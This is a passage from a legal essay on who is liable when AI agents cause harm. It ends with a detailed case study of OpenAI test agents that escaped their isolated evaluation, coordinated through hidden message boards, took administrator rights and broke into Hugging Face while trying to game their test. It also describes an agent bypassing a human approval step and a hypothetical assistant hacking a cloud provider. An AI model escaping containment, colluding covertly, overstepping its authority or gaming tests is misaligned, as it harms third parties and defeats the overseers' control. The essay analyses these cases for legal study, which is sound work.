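Domestic courts already apply a similar doctrine, negligence. A defendant is liable if it owed the claimant a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the kind of damage the duty covers. Coco and de Souza Dias draw this parallel. It raises the question of why to borrow due diligence from international law when negligence already applies to companies.

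One reason is that courts in many countries are reluctant to let strangers recover purely financial losses in negligence. The wholesaler lost a day's orders, but the AI agent broke none of its equipment and injured nobody. A court might therefore reject a negligence claim even if the market-research firm had been extremely careless. The wholesaler would then have to rely on another claim, such as one under a computer-misuse statute. A statutory duty modelled on the no-harm principle could expressly cover such losses.

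Negligence law also makes less allowance for inexperience. English law holds a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. International law gives more weight to resources. Canada, for instance, would not expect a state with limited technical capabilities to respond to an operation it had failed to detect. Applying the same approach to companies would help a two-person deployer that cannot afford a security team.

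It would also create a loophole. The judges in the seabed case held that developing states generally owe the same diligence as rich ones, because mining companies might otherwise move to wherever the rules were weakest. A large firm could similarly put a tiny subsidiary in charge of its riskiest AI agents. It would be better to require every deployer to meet a basic standard, since a firm that cannot afford to supervise an AI agent with command-line access can choose not to deploy one. Deployers with more money and expertise should have to do more.

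Causation can be hard to prove under both doctrines. The wholesaler could easily show that a password block would have prevented the break-in. It would be much harder to show that another month of testing would have revealed the model's tendency and that the developer would then have trained it away. Bosnia lost its claim for compensation on a similar point. A developer can therefore be plainly careless and still pay nothing, because nobody can prove that more care would have prevented the harm.

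### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would add something close to a due diligence requirement to the federal hacking statute. According to Stanciuc's summary, it would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

According to 葉, the bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its AI agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its AI agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

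The rule for developers contains most elements of due diligence: knowledge or the means to obtain it, reasonable measures and a specified harm. The developer of an advanced coding model could hardly deny knowing that the model can hack, so most disputes would be about the safeguards. Because the bill amends the hacking law itself, it also comes close to Chircop's idea that a careless party should answer for the operation, not just for its own carelessness.

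The rule for operators is more lenient, which seems backwards, because in the price-collecting case the market-research firm could have taken the cheapest and most effective precautions. Under the bill, the firm could escape liability by showing that it did not know what its AI agent would do, while the developer would be liable even if it only should have known what the model could do. If "operator" also covers the furniture shop, the shop would escape liability even more easily.

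The criminal penalties are harder to defend than the civil ones. Murphy wants executives to face possible prison terms. Criminal law usually reserves prison for people who meant to do wrong or consciously took a serious risk, and a "should have known" standard would cover people who did neither. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that changing the law to cover AI agents might not help, because hacking statutes are supposed to be technology-neutral. A separate civil duty to take reasonable precautions would avoid both problems.

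Hawley had already proposed something similar in the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025. The bill would make developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that causes harm, as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). It has separate sections on developers and deployers and is not limited to hacking. Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

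### When everybody was careful

The most obvious objection to due diligence is that careful companies can still cause harm. Suppose the developer tested the model thoroughly, the market-research firm blocked outside passwords, and the AI agent got in through a previously unknown flaw. The wholesaler receives no compensation because everyone took reasonable care.

The judges in the seabed case recognised this gap. A sponsoring state that has done everything required of it does not have to pay for damage that the mining company cannot cover, so the judges suggested that a trust fund might compensate the victims. The gap is wider for AI agents because a victim cannot sue the agent itself, while a victim of deep-sea mining can at least pursue the mining company first.

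Defenders of due diligence can reply that unforeseeable harm is rarer than companies claim. A court asks whether a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Computer break-ins by AI agents are now a familiar kind of harm. The seabed opinion ties diligence to current knowledge, which implies that each new incident also raises the standard for everyone else.

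That reply reduces the number of uncompensated victims, but it doesn't help the first person to suffer a new kind of harm. A fund paid for by developers and deployers could help, though somebody would have to decide how much each should contribute. Another option is to drop the requirement of fault. Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between such strict liability and liability for failing to take precautions as a core dispute.

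Even under such a rule, a company that took every sensible precaution would have a good claim not to be called a wrongdoer.

### What is "reasonable" for a new technology?

A second objection is that nobody knows what reasonable care over an AI agent involves. Industries such as aviation have had decades to agree on inspections and safety margins. A deployer in 2026 may be using a model released a month earlier, and a court might judge the deployer's precautions three years later, when the model's failures are well known.

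American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *PL*.

Suppose it would cost the market-research firm $5,000 a year to have someone approve new logins, and a break-in would cost its victim $400,000. The firm should pay for the approvals if the yearly chance of a break-in is 2%, which makes the expected loss $8,000, but it need not if the chance is 1%, which makes the expected loss $4,000. For a new model, nobody may be able to tell which estimate is right, so the firm cannot know in advance whether skipping the approvals is careless.

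But many precautions are easier to judge. If blocking outside passwords costs $100, the firm should do it whenever the yearly chance of a break-in is above 1 in 4,000. Even people whose reasonable estimates of the risk differ widely could agree that the block is worth it. Courts could begin with cheap precautions like this and leave the harder ones until there is more evidence.

Courts can require a precaution before it becomes standard in an industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the American coast after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable even though most tugs did not carry radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Similarly, the fact that competitors also let their AI agents run unmonitored should not be enough on its own to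 excuse a deployer.

Under a flexible standard, a company may do what experts recommend and still find that a court expected more. Legislators could reduce that uncertainty by listing minimum measures, such as keeping logs and a working off switch, without treating the list as complete, since a fixed list could soon be out of date. 葉 reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that within as little as twelve months models might develop a language people cannot understand, and that nobody has a reliable way to monitor such systems. If that happened, a deployer that now supervises its AI agents mainly by reading their messages would need another way to notice that one was about to use a stolen password.

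## Relying on private liability law instead of borrowed tests

Private law, the rules under which people and companies sue each other, includes negligence, contract and product liability. Courts use all three to decide who pays for a loss, and have adapted them to railways, medicines and software. On this view, courts can do the same for AI agents and don't need tests that judges devised for states and militias.

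The International Court of Justice had to decide whether a state had committed a wrong, but the wholesaler in the price-collecting case mostly wants its money back. A domestic court can sometimes order a company to pay without finding that the company did anything wrong, and the company may then recover part of the money from its suppliers or insurer. Legislatures can also choose who pays on grounds unrelated to control.

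### The incentive to avoid control

In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes the best argument against relying on control. He is criticising a simple use of agency law, so extending his argument to state-responsibility tests is an analogy.

Kolt wants liability to compensate people whom AI agents harm and to make the companies behind those agents more careful. Several companies usually contribute to the harm, and if a court looks for the most blameworthy one, each can blame the AI agent's autonomy. Kolt cites research suggesting that companies may deliberately spread work across a supply chain to obscure responsibility.

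Agency law could make this worse, because a principal's liability for a legal agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes another scholar's warning that operators could avoid liability by "failing to control the AI programs they operate". Suppose a court holds the market-research firm liable only if it controlled the break-in. A firm that pays someone to approve every new login would then be liable because of that safeguard, while a competitor that lets its AI agents log in wherever they can would avoid both the salary and the liability.

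Kolt would instead choose defendants by how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy it. A court would consider each party's information (such as safety test results), its ability to change how the AI agent was built or run, and its expertise and money. In the price-collecting case, the developer probably knows most about the model and has the most money, while the firm could most easily have stopped the break-in. The furniture shop ranks last on nearly all of these factors.

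Kolt finds agency law more useful for deciding when liability should arise. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, a principal is liable for wrongs it authorised or ratified, and for its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising the legal agent. A comparable rule for AI would cover a firm that carelessly chose a model known for misusing passwords, even if nothing in the system prompt allowed a break-in. The Restatement limits liability to foreseeable harm, but Kolt doubts this limit suits AI agents while their behaviour is so unpredictable and outsiders can see so little of it.

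The Restatement also holds legal agents with special skills to a higher standard, which suggests a higher standard for an AI agent built for one field than for a general-purpose one. Kolt worries that rich developers such as OpenAI and Google would then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies, whose agents might be less safe. A liability rule can therefore discourage specialisation as well as control, both of which are useful.

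### Which tests the objection defeats

Kolt's objection is strongest against effective control, because a deployer loses nothing by keeping its instructions vague to avoid that test. Overall control is harder to avoid, since a company can hardly sell a service without organising it. But it could pay another company to coordinate its AI agents, or use a model that creates and directs its own sub-agents, and then argue that nobody on its staff had planned anything. If the law treats the AI agent as part of its deployer, the deployer gains nothing by controlling the agent less, though it might still try to have another company count as the deployer.

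The objection barely applies to due diligence, under which failing to control the AI agent can itself be the breach. Kolt's first criterion is close to the one in *Bosnian Genocide*, where Serbia's duty depended on its capacity to influence the killers. Due diligence has a related weakness, because a duty that grows with knowledge and capacity gives companies a reason to acquire less of both. A developer might skip the safety tests from which it would have learned about the passwords. Courts can mostly prevent this by asking what the developer should have known. Kolt's criteria need the same correction, or a developer that ran no tests would look less liable than one that ran hundreds.

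Kolt's second criterion, the resources to pay, has no counterpart in the attribution tests. It matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If the market-research firm faces a 2% yearly chance of a $400,000 break-in, the expected loss is $8,000 a year, so the firm ought to spend $5,000 a year on approving new logins. But if it has only $50,000 in assets, its own expected loss is $1,000 a year, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest, and it has no financial reason to pay for the approvals. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

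Making a richer developer liable as well would give somebody with money a reason to insist on the approvals. But it would also make the developer pay for another company's carelessness just because the developer is rich. Large companies would then want to put their AI agents in subsidiaries with few assets. Compulsory insurance is a fairer solution to the same problem. An insurer that would have to pay the full $400,000 has good reason to charge the firm more if nobody approves its logins.

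### Ordinary tort law with some repairs

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025), a law professor at KU Leuven, analyses liability in economic terms and concludes that AI agents are largely comparable to traditional products. This contradicts the common assumption that AI is too unpredictable and opaque for tort law, the part of private law that covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Tort law runs into problems mainly when a system is very complex or opaque, or when much of its benefit goes to outsiders. A company that pays for all the harm its AI agent does but keeps only part of the benefit may withdraw a service that was worth having. Herbosch thinks these problems call for targeted changes rather than a new body of law.

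Herbosch compares proving causation in AI cases to proving it in medical malpractice. If a doctor misses a tumour, nobody may know whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient, but courts have still had to decide such cases. Some American states allow compensation for the patient's lost chance. Under that approach, if another month of testing would have had a 30% chance of preventing the break-in, the developer would pay 30% of the wholesaler's $400,000 loss, or $120,000. This would help with claims against careless developers that now fail for lack of proof. But the House of Lords rejected this approach for a medical claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), so the precedent is less clear than Herbosch suggests.

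Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one bottle, from a design defect, which affects every bottle. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that manufacturers are strictly liable for the crack, whereas courts may judge a design by a test close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. Herbosch acknowledges that the distinction does not fit AI neatly. The proposal would help the wholesaler if the model used the password because somebody had mislabelled its training examples, but much less if the developer had deliberately rewarded persistence, since that looks like a design choice.

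Herbosch limits the analysis to AI that performs specific, targeted tasks. That makes the comparison with products easier, because a court can ask whether a spam filter filters spam. A defect is harder to define in an AI agent that its developer sells for almost any work a person can do on a computer.

### What Singapore's lawyers found

In 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than twenty lawyers from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, how private law applies to AI agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports their discussions and makes no specific policy recommendations. Most of the group thought that existing law could handle many cases, but that claimants would find it very hard to prove what had gone wrong.

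The group was most confident about contracts between companies in the supply chain. For example, a company whose AI agents buy goods can negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. But an outsider such as the wholesaler generally cannot enforce a contract between other companies. Stronger parties can also use contracts to disclaim responsibility, and the group feared that each company in the chain would do this in turn until the user bore all the risk.

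Rules that depend on knowledge or intention work well when an AI agent follows its instructions, because a court can attribute the intention to whoever gave them, but they work badly when the agent departs from those instructions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a glitch led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the trades, partly because it looked to what the programmer knew when writing the program, and the programmer had not known of any mistake. That approach makes sense for a program with fixed rules. But the programmer of an AI agent may never have considered the choice the agent made, so the same approach might let the company running the agent disown the result.

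Foreseeability is less of an obstacle than it seems, because usually only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that the agent would cause financial losses.

Some members argued that, because everyone knows AI agents behave unexpectedly, companies have foreseen and accepted the risk of whatever the agents do. One member described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. But if knowing that something might go wrong were enough to make a loss foreseeable, every loss would be foreseeable, and negligence liability would lose one of its main limits.

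The group then applied negligence law to a hypothetical case. Alice has told her personal assistant agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action. The agent has to sign her up for a popular class at midnight, but it can't open the document with her details because the cloud provider storing it is down for maintenance. Alice is asleep and the class may soon fill up, so the agent hacks the provider. The hack causes more downtime and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

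The provider and its customers would have trouble with almost every part of a negligence claim. The company that built the assistant may not owe them a duty of care, because its relationship with them is so distant that the duty would extend to almost everyone. If there is a duty, a court has to decide what each party should have done with what it controlled. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions more reliably and disclosed its failures, and the company that built the assistant could have tested for illegal shortcuts. The supplier of the browser tool can reply that its tool worked correctly, and Alice had already added a safeguard, which the agent ignored. A court might also decide that hacking was too far removed from running errands for anyone to have foreseen it. The break-in could also have happened even if everyone involved had been careful, in which case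 the victims would bear their own losses.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability would avoid much of this, because victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. It usually applies to defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the owner of a reservoir had to pay when water burst out and flooded a neighbour's mine. Some of the Singapore lawyers thought an AI agent's unexpected behaviour was rather like the escaping water, but others did not want to classify AI agents as dangerous. Model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) avoids most of that dispute by making only the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, and only for catastrophic harm, so it would not help the wholesaler.

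Opponents of strict liability in the Singapore group argued that it treats a developer that invested in testing the same as one that did not. This is true in court, but the developer that tested its model should have fewer accidents to pay for, so it still benefits from being careful. The argument is more convincing about users, who might ask for reckless things if somebody else always paid. The group also worried that unlimited liability would keep firms out of the market. It discussed capping liability, restricting it to high-risk uses, and limiting how far along a chain of consequences it extends.

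The European Union has already chosen a form of strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. According to Access Partnership's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2026), the directive treats software, including AI, as a product and addresses behaviour that changes after deployment. It also requires companies to disclose evidence and allows courts to presume certain facts in the claimant's favour.

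A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, so a company is not liable for everything its AI agent does. The directive protects only natural persons. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. The wholesaler is a company that lost a day's orders, so the directive gives it no claim. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

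### Draft laws and a warning in the United States

According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), American courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product, and developers argue that state product liability laws do not apply to them. This uncertainty matters more because the Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators liable for it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this approach to cause conflicts over who pays.

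Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The price-collecting case makes the warning plausible. The wholesaler's claim under the hacking statute might fail because nobody intended the break-in, its negligence claim because the loss was purely financial, and its product liability claim because a court might not regard the model as a product. None of these claims is certain to fail, and a careless firm could still lose. But if lawsuits are meant to replace regulation, a company that escapes liability may have answered to nobody at any stage. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that essential gaps remain, especially for developers.

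Two draft laws would fill part of the gap if enacted. Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that it would make developers liable even when they took reasonable care, and would make it easier for third parties to sue them. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is almost exactly the wholesaler's complaint. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that this bill is also a discussion draft, that it has one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

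Both drafts put the liability on the developer. This fits Kolt's criterion of ability to pay, but the market-research firm could have prevented the break-in with a $100 password block. Unless the developer could recover some of the money from the firm, the firm would have little reason to buy the block.

### Private law also has to decide whose act it was

Defenders of the borrowed tests can reply that private law must also solve the problem of attribution. An AI agent is not a legal person, as Solicitors Journal points out, so a court must connect its conduct to somebody before it can order anyone to pay. Vicarious liability makes that connection for employees, and *Quoine* made it for trading programs. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI, but does not decide which of them should answer for it.

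Strict liability also requires choosing a defendant. American product liability law postpones that choice by letting a victim sue any company in the supply chain. The Singapore group considered having one company compensate the victim first and then recover contributions from the others, but thought it would be hard to decide which company should pay first, or even which companies should contribute.

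Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act has a more definite rule. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, but could still be liable for misusing the system or modifying it without authorisation. In the price-collecting case, a court applying that rule would have to decide whether a system prompt telling the agent to try any credentials it finds is misuse. The court would then be examining what the firm had directed, much as the International Court of Justice examined what the United States had directed in *Nicaragua*.

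Defenders of the borrowed tests also value the international cases for their detailed reasoning about loose relationships. A domestic judge could assess a developer's careless training separately from a customer's fraud, much as the court in *Nicaragua* assessed the CIA's manual separately from the contras' crimes.

But private law has its own reasoning about such relationships. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for helping Islamic State. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had no particular connection with the attack. The decision would protect the supplier of a general-purpose model for much the same reasons as *Nicaragua*, and an American judge could cite it more easily. Much earlier, Roman law let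 creditors sue a slave's owner for the full amount of a deal the owner had ordered, but otherwise generally only up to the value of the property the owner had let the slave manage. A modern legislature could similarly make a deployer fully liable for what it ordered and cap its liability for the agent's other actions.

The duty in *Corfu Channel* may be the most useful thing to borrow. Albania owed it to other states generally, so Britain didn't need a special relationship with Albania to rely on it. Alice's cloud provider, by contrast, might lose its negligence claim because its relationship with the company that built her assistant wasn't close enough. A statute could give deployers a similar duty of care towards anyone whose systems their AI agents can reach. If that duty also covered financial losses, the wholesaler could bring an ordinary negligence claim without having to prove who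 controlled the break-in.

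## One incident under every test: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the agents and given them their tasks, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user, roles normally divided between companies. The case therefore tests whether a company can avoid responsibility simply because its AI agents chose the target themselves.

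The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which came with a longer technical report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

### The task and the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an AI agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. METR found that the instructions clearly allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and off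 the internet.

Many of the 898 exercises were impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Stuck agents discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and obtained four private code repositories and some internal data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to persist and to work with other agents.

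METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the exercises. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected a scorer to read their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online. On both accounts, the agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test. The break-in didn't help them do so, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag.

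The evidence about motive is less reliable because METR left much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. METR found that these readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. But the transcripts leave little doubt that many agents knew they had left their task. One reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized," before carrying on, while others refused to take part.

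### What OpenAI saw

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

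On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store, and responders found that agents had given themselves administrator rights in it. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board and another way onto the internet.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert about its own network. OpenAI had a system that monitored its models' written reasoning for misconduct but was not running it on these tests.

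### Instructions and effective control

No court has applied the state-responsibility tests to OpenAI, so the results here are an application by analogy.

OpenAI instructed its agents to hack, but only the programs it had assigned to them. That instruction is much clearer than the furniture shop's request for a price list. An agent given an impossible exercise could always have given up and failed, and METR treats those exercises as an unintended fault in ExploitGym, so they differ from a request that nobody can carry out lawfully. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how OpenAI would enforce its rule about the specified flaw. The rule therefore gave them a motive, which makes the exercise badly designed, but it was not an order to attack.

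Many agents did receive such orders, but from other agents. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because its task did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. If that order counted as OpenAI's, OpenAI would have instructed the attack. But it would count only if the agent that gave it was already acting for OpenAI, which is what the test is supposed to establish.

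Whether OpenAI had effective control depends partly on how one describes the operation. OpenAI controlled the evaluation, because it chose the exercises, the computing budgets and the starting date, but it did not control the attack, which it did not know about. It is better to treat the attack alone as the operation, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to stay on isolated machines and the attack departed from that plan.

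OpenAI could have ended the attack by shutting down the agents, but having that power without using it doesn't amount to control of the attack. A large group of agents, including the main coordinators, did stop suddenly early on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but could not find out why. Without evidence that somebody at OpenAI stopped them because of the attack, this doesn't show control either. Under both tests, then, the agents acted too autonomously for the attack to be attributed to OpenAI, even though no other company directed them.

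### Why the hacking statute fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a similar problem. The legal news site Mondaq summarizes the offence as obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a human who knowingly broke in like this would commit a crime, but finds the question more complex for an AI agent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the statute when the "actor" is an autonomous agent.

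Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* takes the opposite view, that OpenAI's announcement seems to contain every element of a violation. This is plausible if the agents' state of mind counts as OpenAI's, since their written reasoning shows a clear awareness of wrongdoing. But Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. American courts do hold companies responsible for crimes their employees commit on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, but those employees are people who can have a guilty mind. Here a court would have to attribute the software's state of mind to OpenAI as well as its actions.

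The other possibility is to look for intent among OpenAI's staff, who wanted the agents to break into programs, but only ones that OpenAI was entitled to attack. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. A prosecutor could use that approach to argue that OpenAI as a whole knew its agents were escaping. But knowing that agents might escape is different from intending them to enter Hugging Face's servers, and combining employees' knowledge cannot create an intention that none of them had.

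Amazon's case against Perplexity was easier in this respect because nobody suggested the access was accidental. The trial judge found that Perplexity had kept accessing Amazon's systems after a warning, according to Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*.

The gap affects compensation as well as punishment. Victims can sue under the federal statute only if it was violated, so Hugging Face, like a prosecutor, would have to prove intent.

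### Overall control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked much more like an organised group than most software fleets do. One acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming jobs and for halting or vetoing each other's plans.

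OpenAI had trained and equipped this group, and had taught its main model to collaborate. But *Tadić* also requires a role in organising the group. OpenAI had planned separate exercises for agents that were supposed to work alone, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of the message board. A sponsor can be responsible for a group that disobeys it, but it is hard to argue that OpenAI coordinated a group it had tried to prevent from forming.

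Attribution under this test is therefore doubtful. Awkwardly, OpenAI's failed attempt to isolate its agents works in its favour. If it had instead switched on the tools that let them cooperate, it would have organised the group itself and would much more clearly be responsible.

### The agents as part of OpenAI

If an AI agent counts as part of whoever deploys it, OpenAI is responsible for the break-in, because only a small number of its staff used the research model and it was running in OpenAI's own test. The agents used other people's systems as staging posts, but they still depended on OpenAI to run.

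OpenAI could object that complete dependence requires the sponsor to actually exercise control, and that the company had plainly lost control by 11 July. But the International Court of Justice developed that requirement for outsiders such as the contras, who existed independently of the United States. A state's army remains part of the state even when its officers cannot control it. The agents did not exist independently of OpenAI, so an army is the closer comparison.

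OpenAI can't rely on the agents having exceeded their authority either, unless they were acting for a private purpose. Some abandoned their own exercises to help the group, and one noted that they had "diverged" from the original task. But the group was still trying to pass OpenAI's test. Unlike the Morrisons auditor, who acted on a grudge, the agents were overdoing their job. The comparison with soldiers in uniform is weaker, because for several days Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were.

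The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is relying on a similar theory in court. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer, and cites California's AB 316. It sued under California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes access to it.

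The word "causes" helps LASST because LASST need not prove that the agents' acts were OpenAI's own. It still has to prove knowledge, which AB 316 does not establish. LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### Due diligence and California's suit

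OpenAI is in a much weaker position under due diligence, because it had so much warning. Before it resumed the tests on 7 July, its staff had seen agents reach the internet, use a message board and take over the software store. The people who saw the internet access in May apparently did not get that information to the leaders who dealt with the outage in July. A state could not use that excuse, since it answers for what its ministries fail to tell each other. OpenAI could also have prevented the attack by leaving the tests switched off.

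In its defence, OpenAI can say that it had tested the isolated environment and repaired the faults it found, and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. But the agents had already found a previously unknown flaw in the same software in June, so OpenAI could have foreseen another escape, even if it could not have foreseen the route.

OpenAI can also argue that it had to remove safeguards to measure what its models could do. It later found that ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during these exercises, but using them might have spoiled the measurement. That argument does not apply to monitoring, because a system that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff does not change what the agents can do.

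It is less certain that monitoring would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says its August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but by then OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors. The July version might have missed more. Hugging Face would have to deal with this uncertainty if it sued in negligence for its losses.

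On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on a theory close to due diligence. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which lets the state ask a court to end conduct that endangers the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

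Bonta faults OpenAI for its own failure to prevent the attack, though his phrase "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" attributes the attack itself to the company. California courts have similarly based public nuisance liability on the defendant's own conduct. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous.

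Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. An order to change practices concerns future conduct, so the uncertainty about what July's monitoring would have caught matters less than it would in a claim for damages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Singling out OpenAI may be unfair, but the reply is a poor defence to a charge of carelessness, because if every lab had identified the problem, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

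### Strict liability

Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, and OpenAI has admitted that they broke in. It would be harder to find a strict liability rule that applies. Product liability is a poor fit because OpenAI never sold or released the research model. The rule about escaping reservoir water fits better, since OpenAI was keeping something on its premises that could do damage if it got out. OpenAI's best defence to a claim of carelessness would be that nobody could have found the flaws that let the agents escape. But that would mean the tests are dangerous even when a company is careful, which is a standard reason for imposing strict liability. However, English courts have confined the reservoir rule to damage to land, and a court elsewhere might be equally reluctant to extend it to stolen data.

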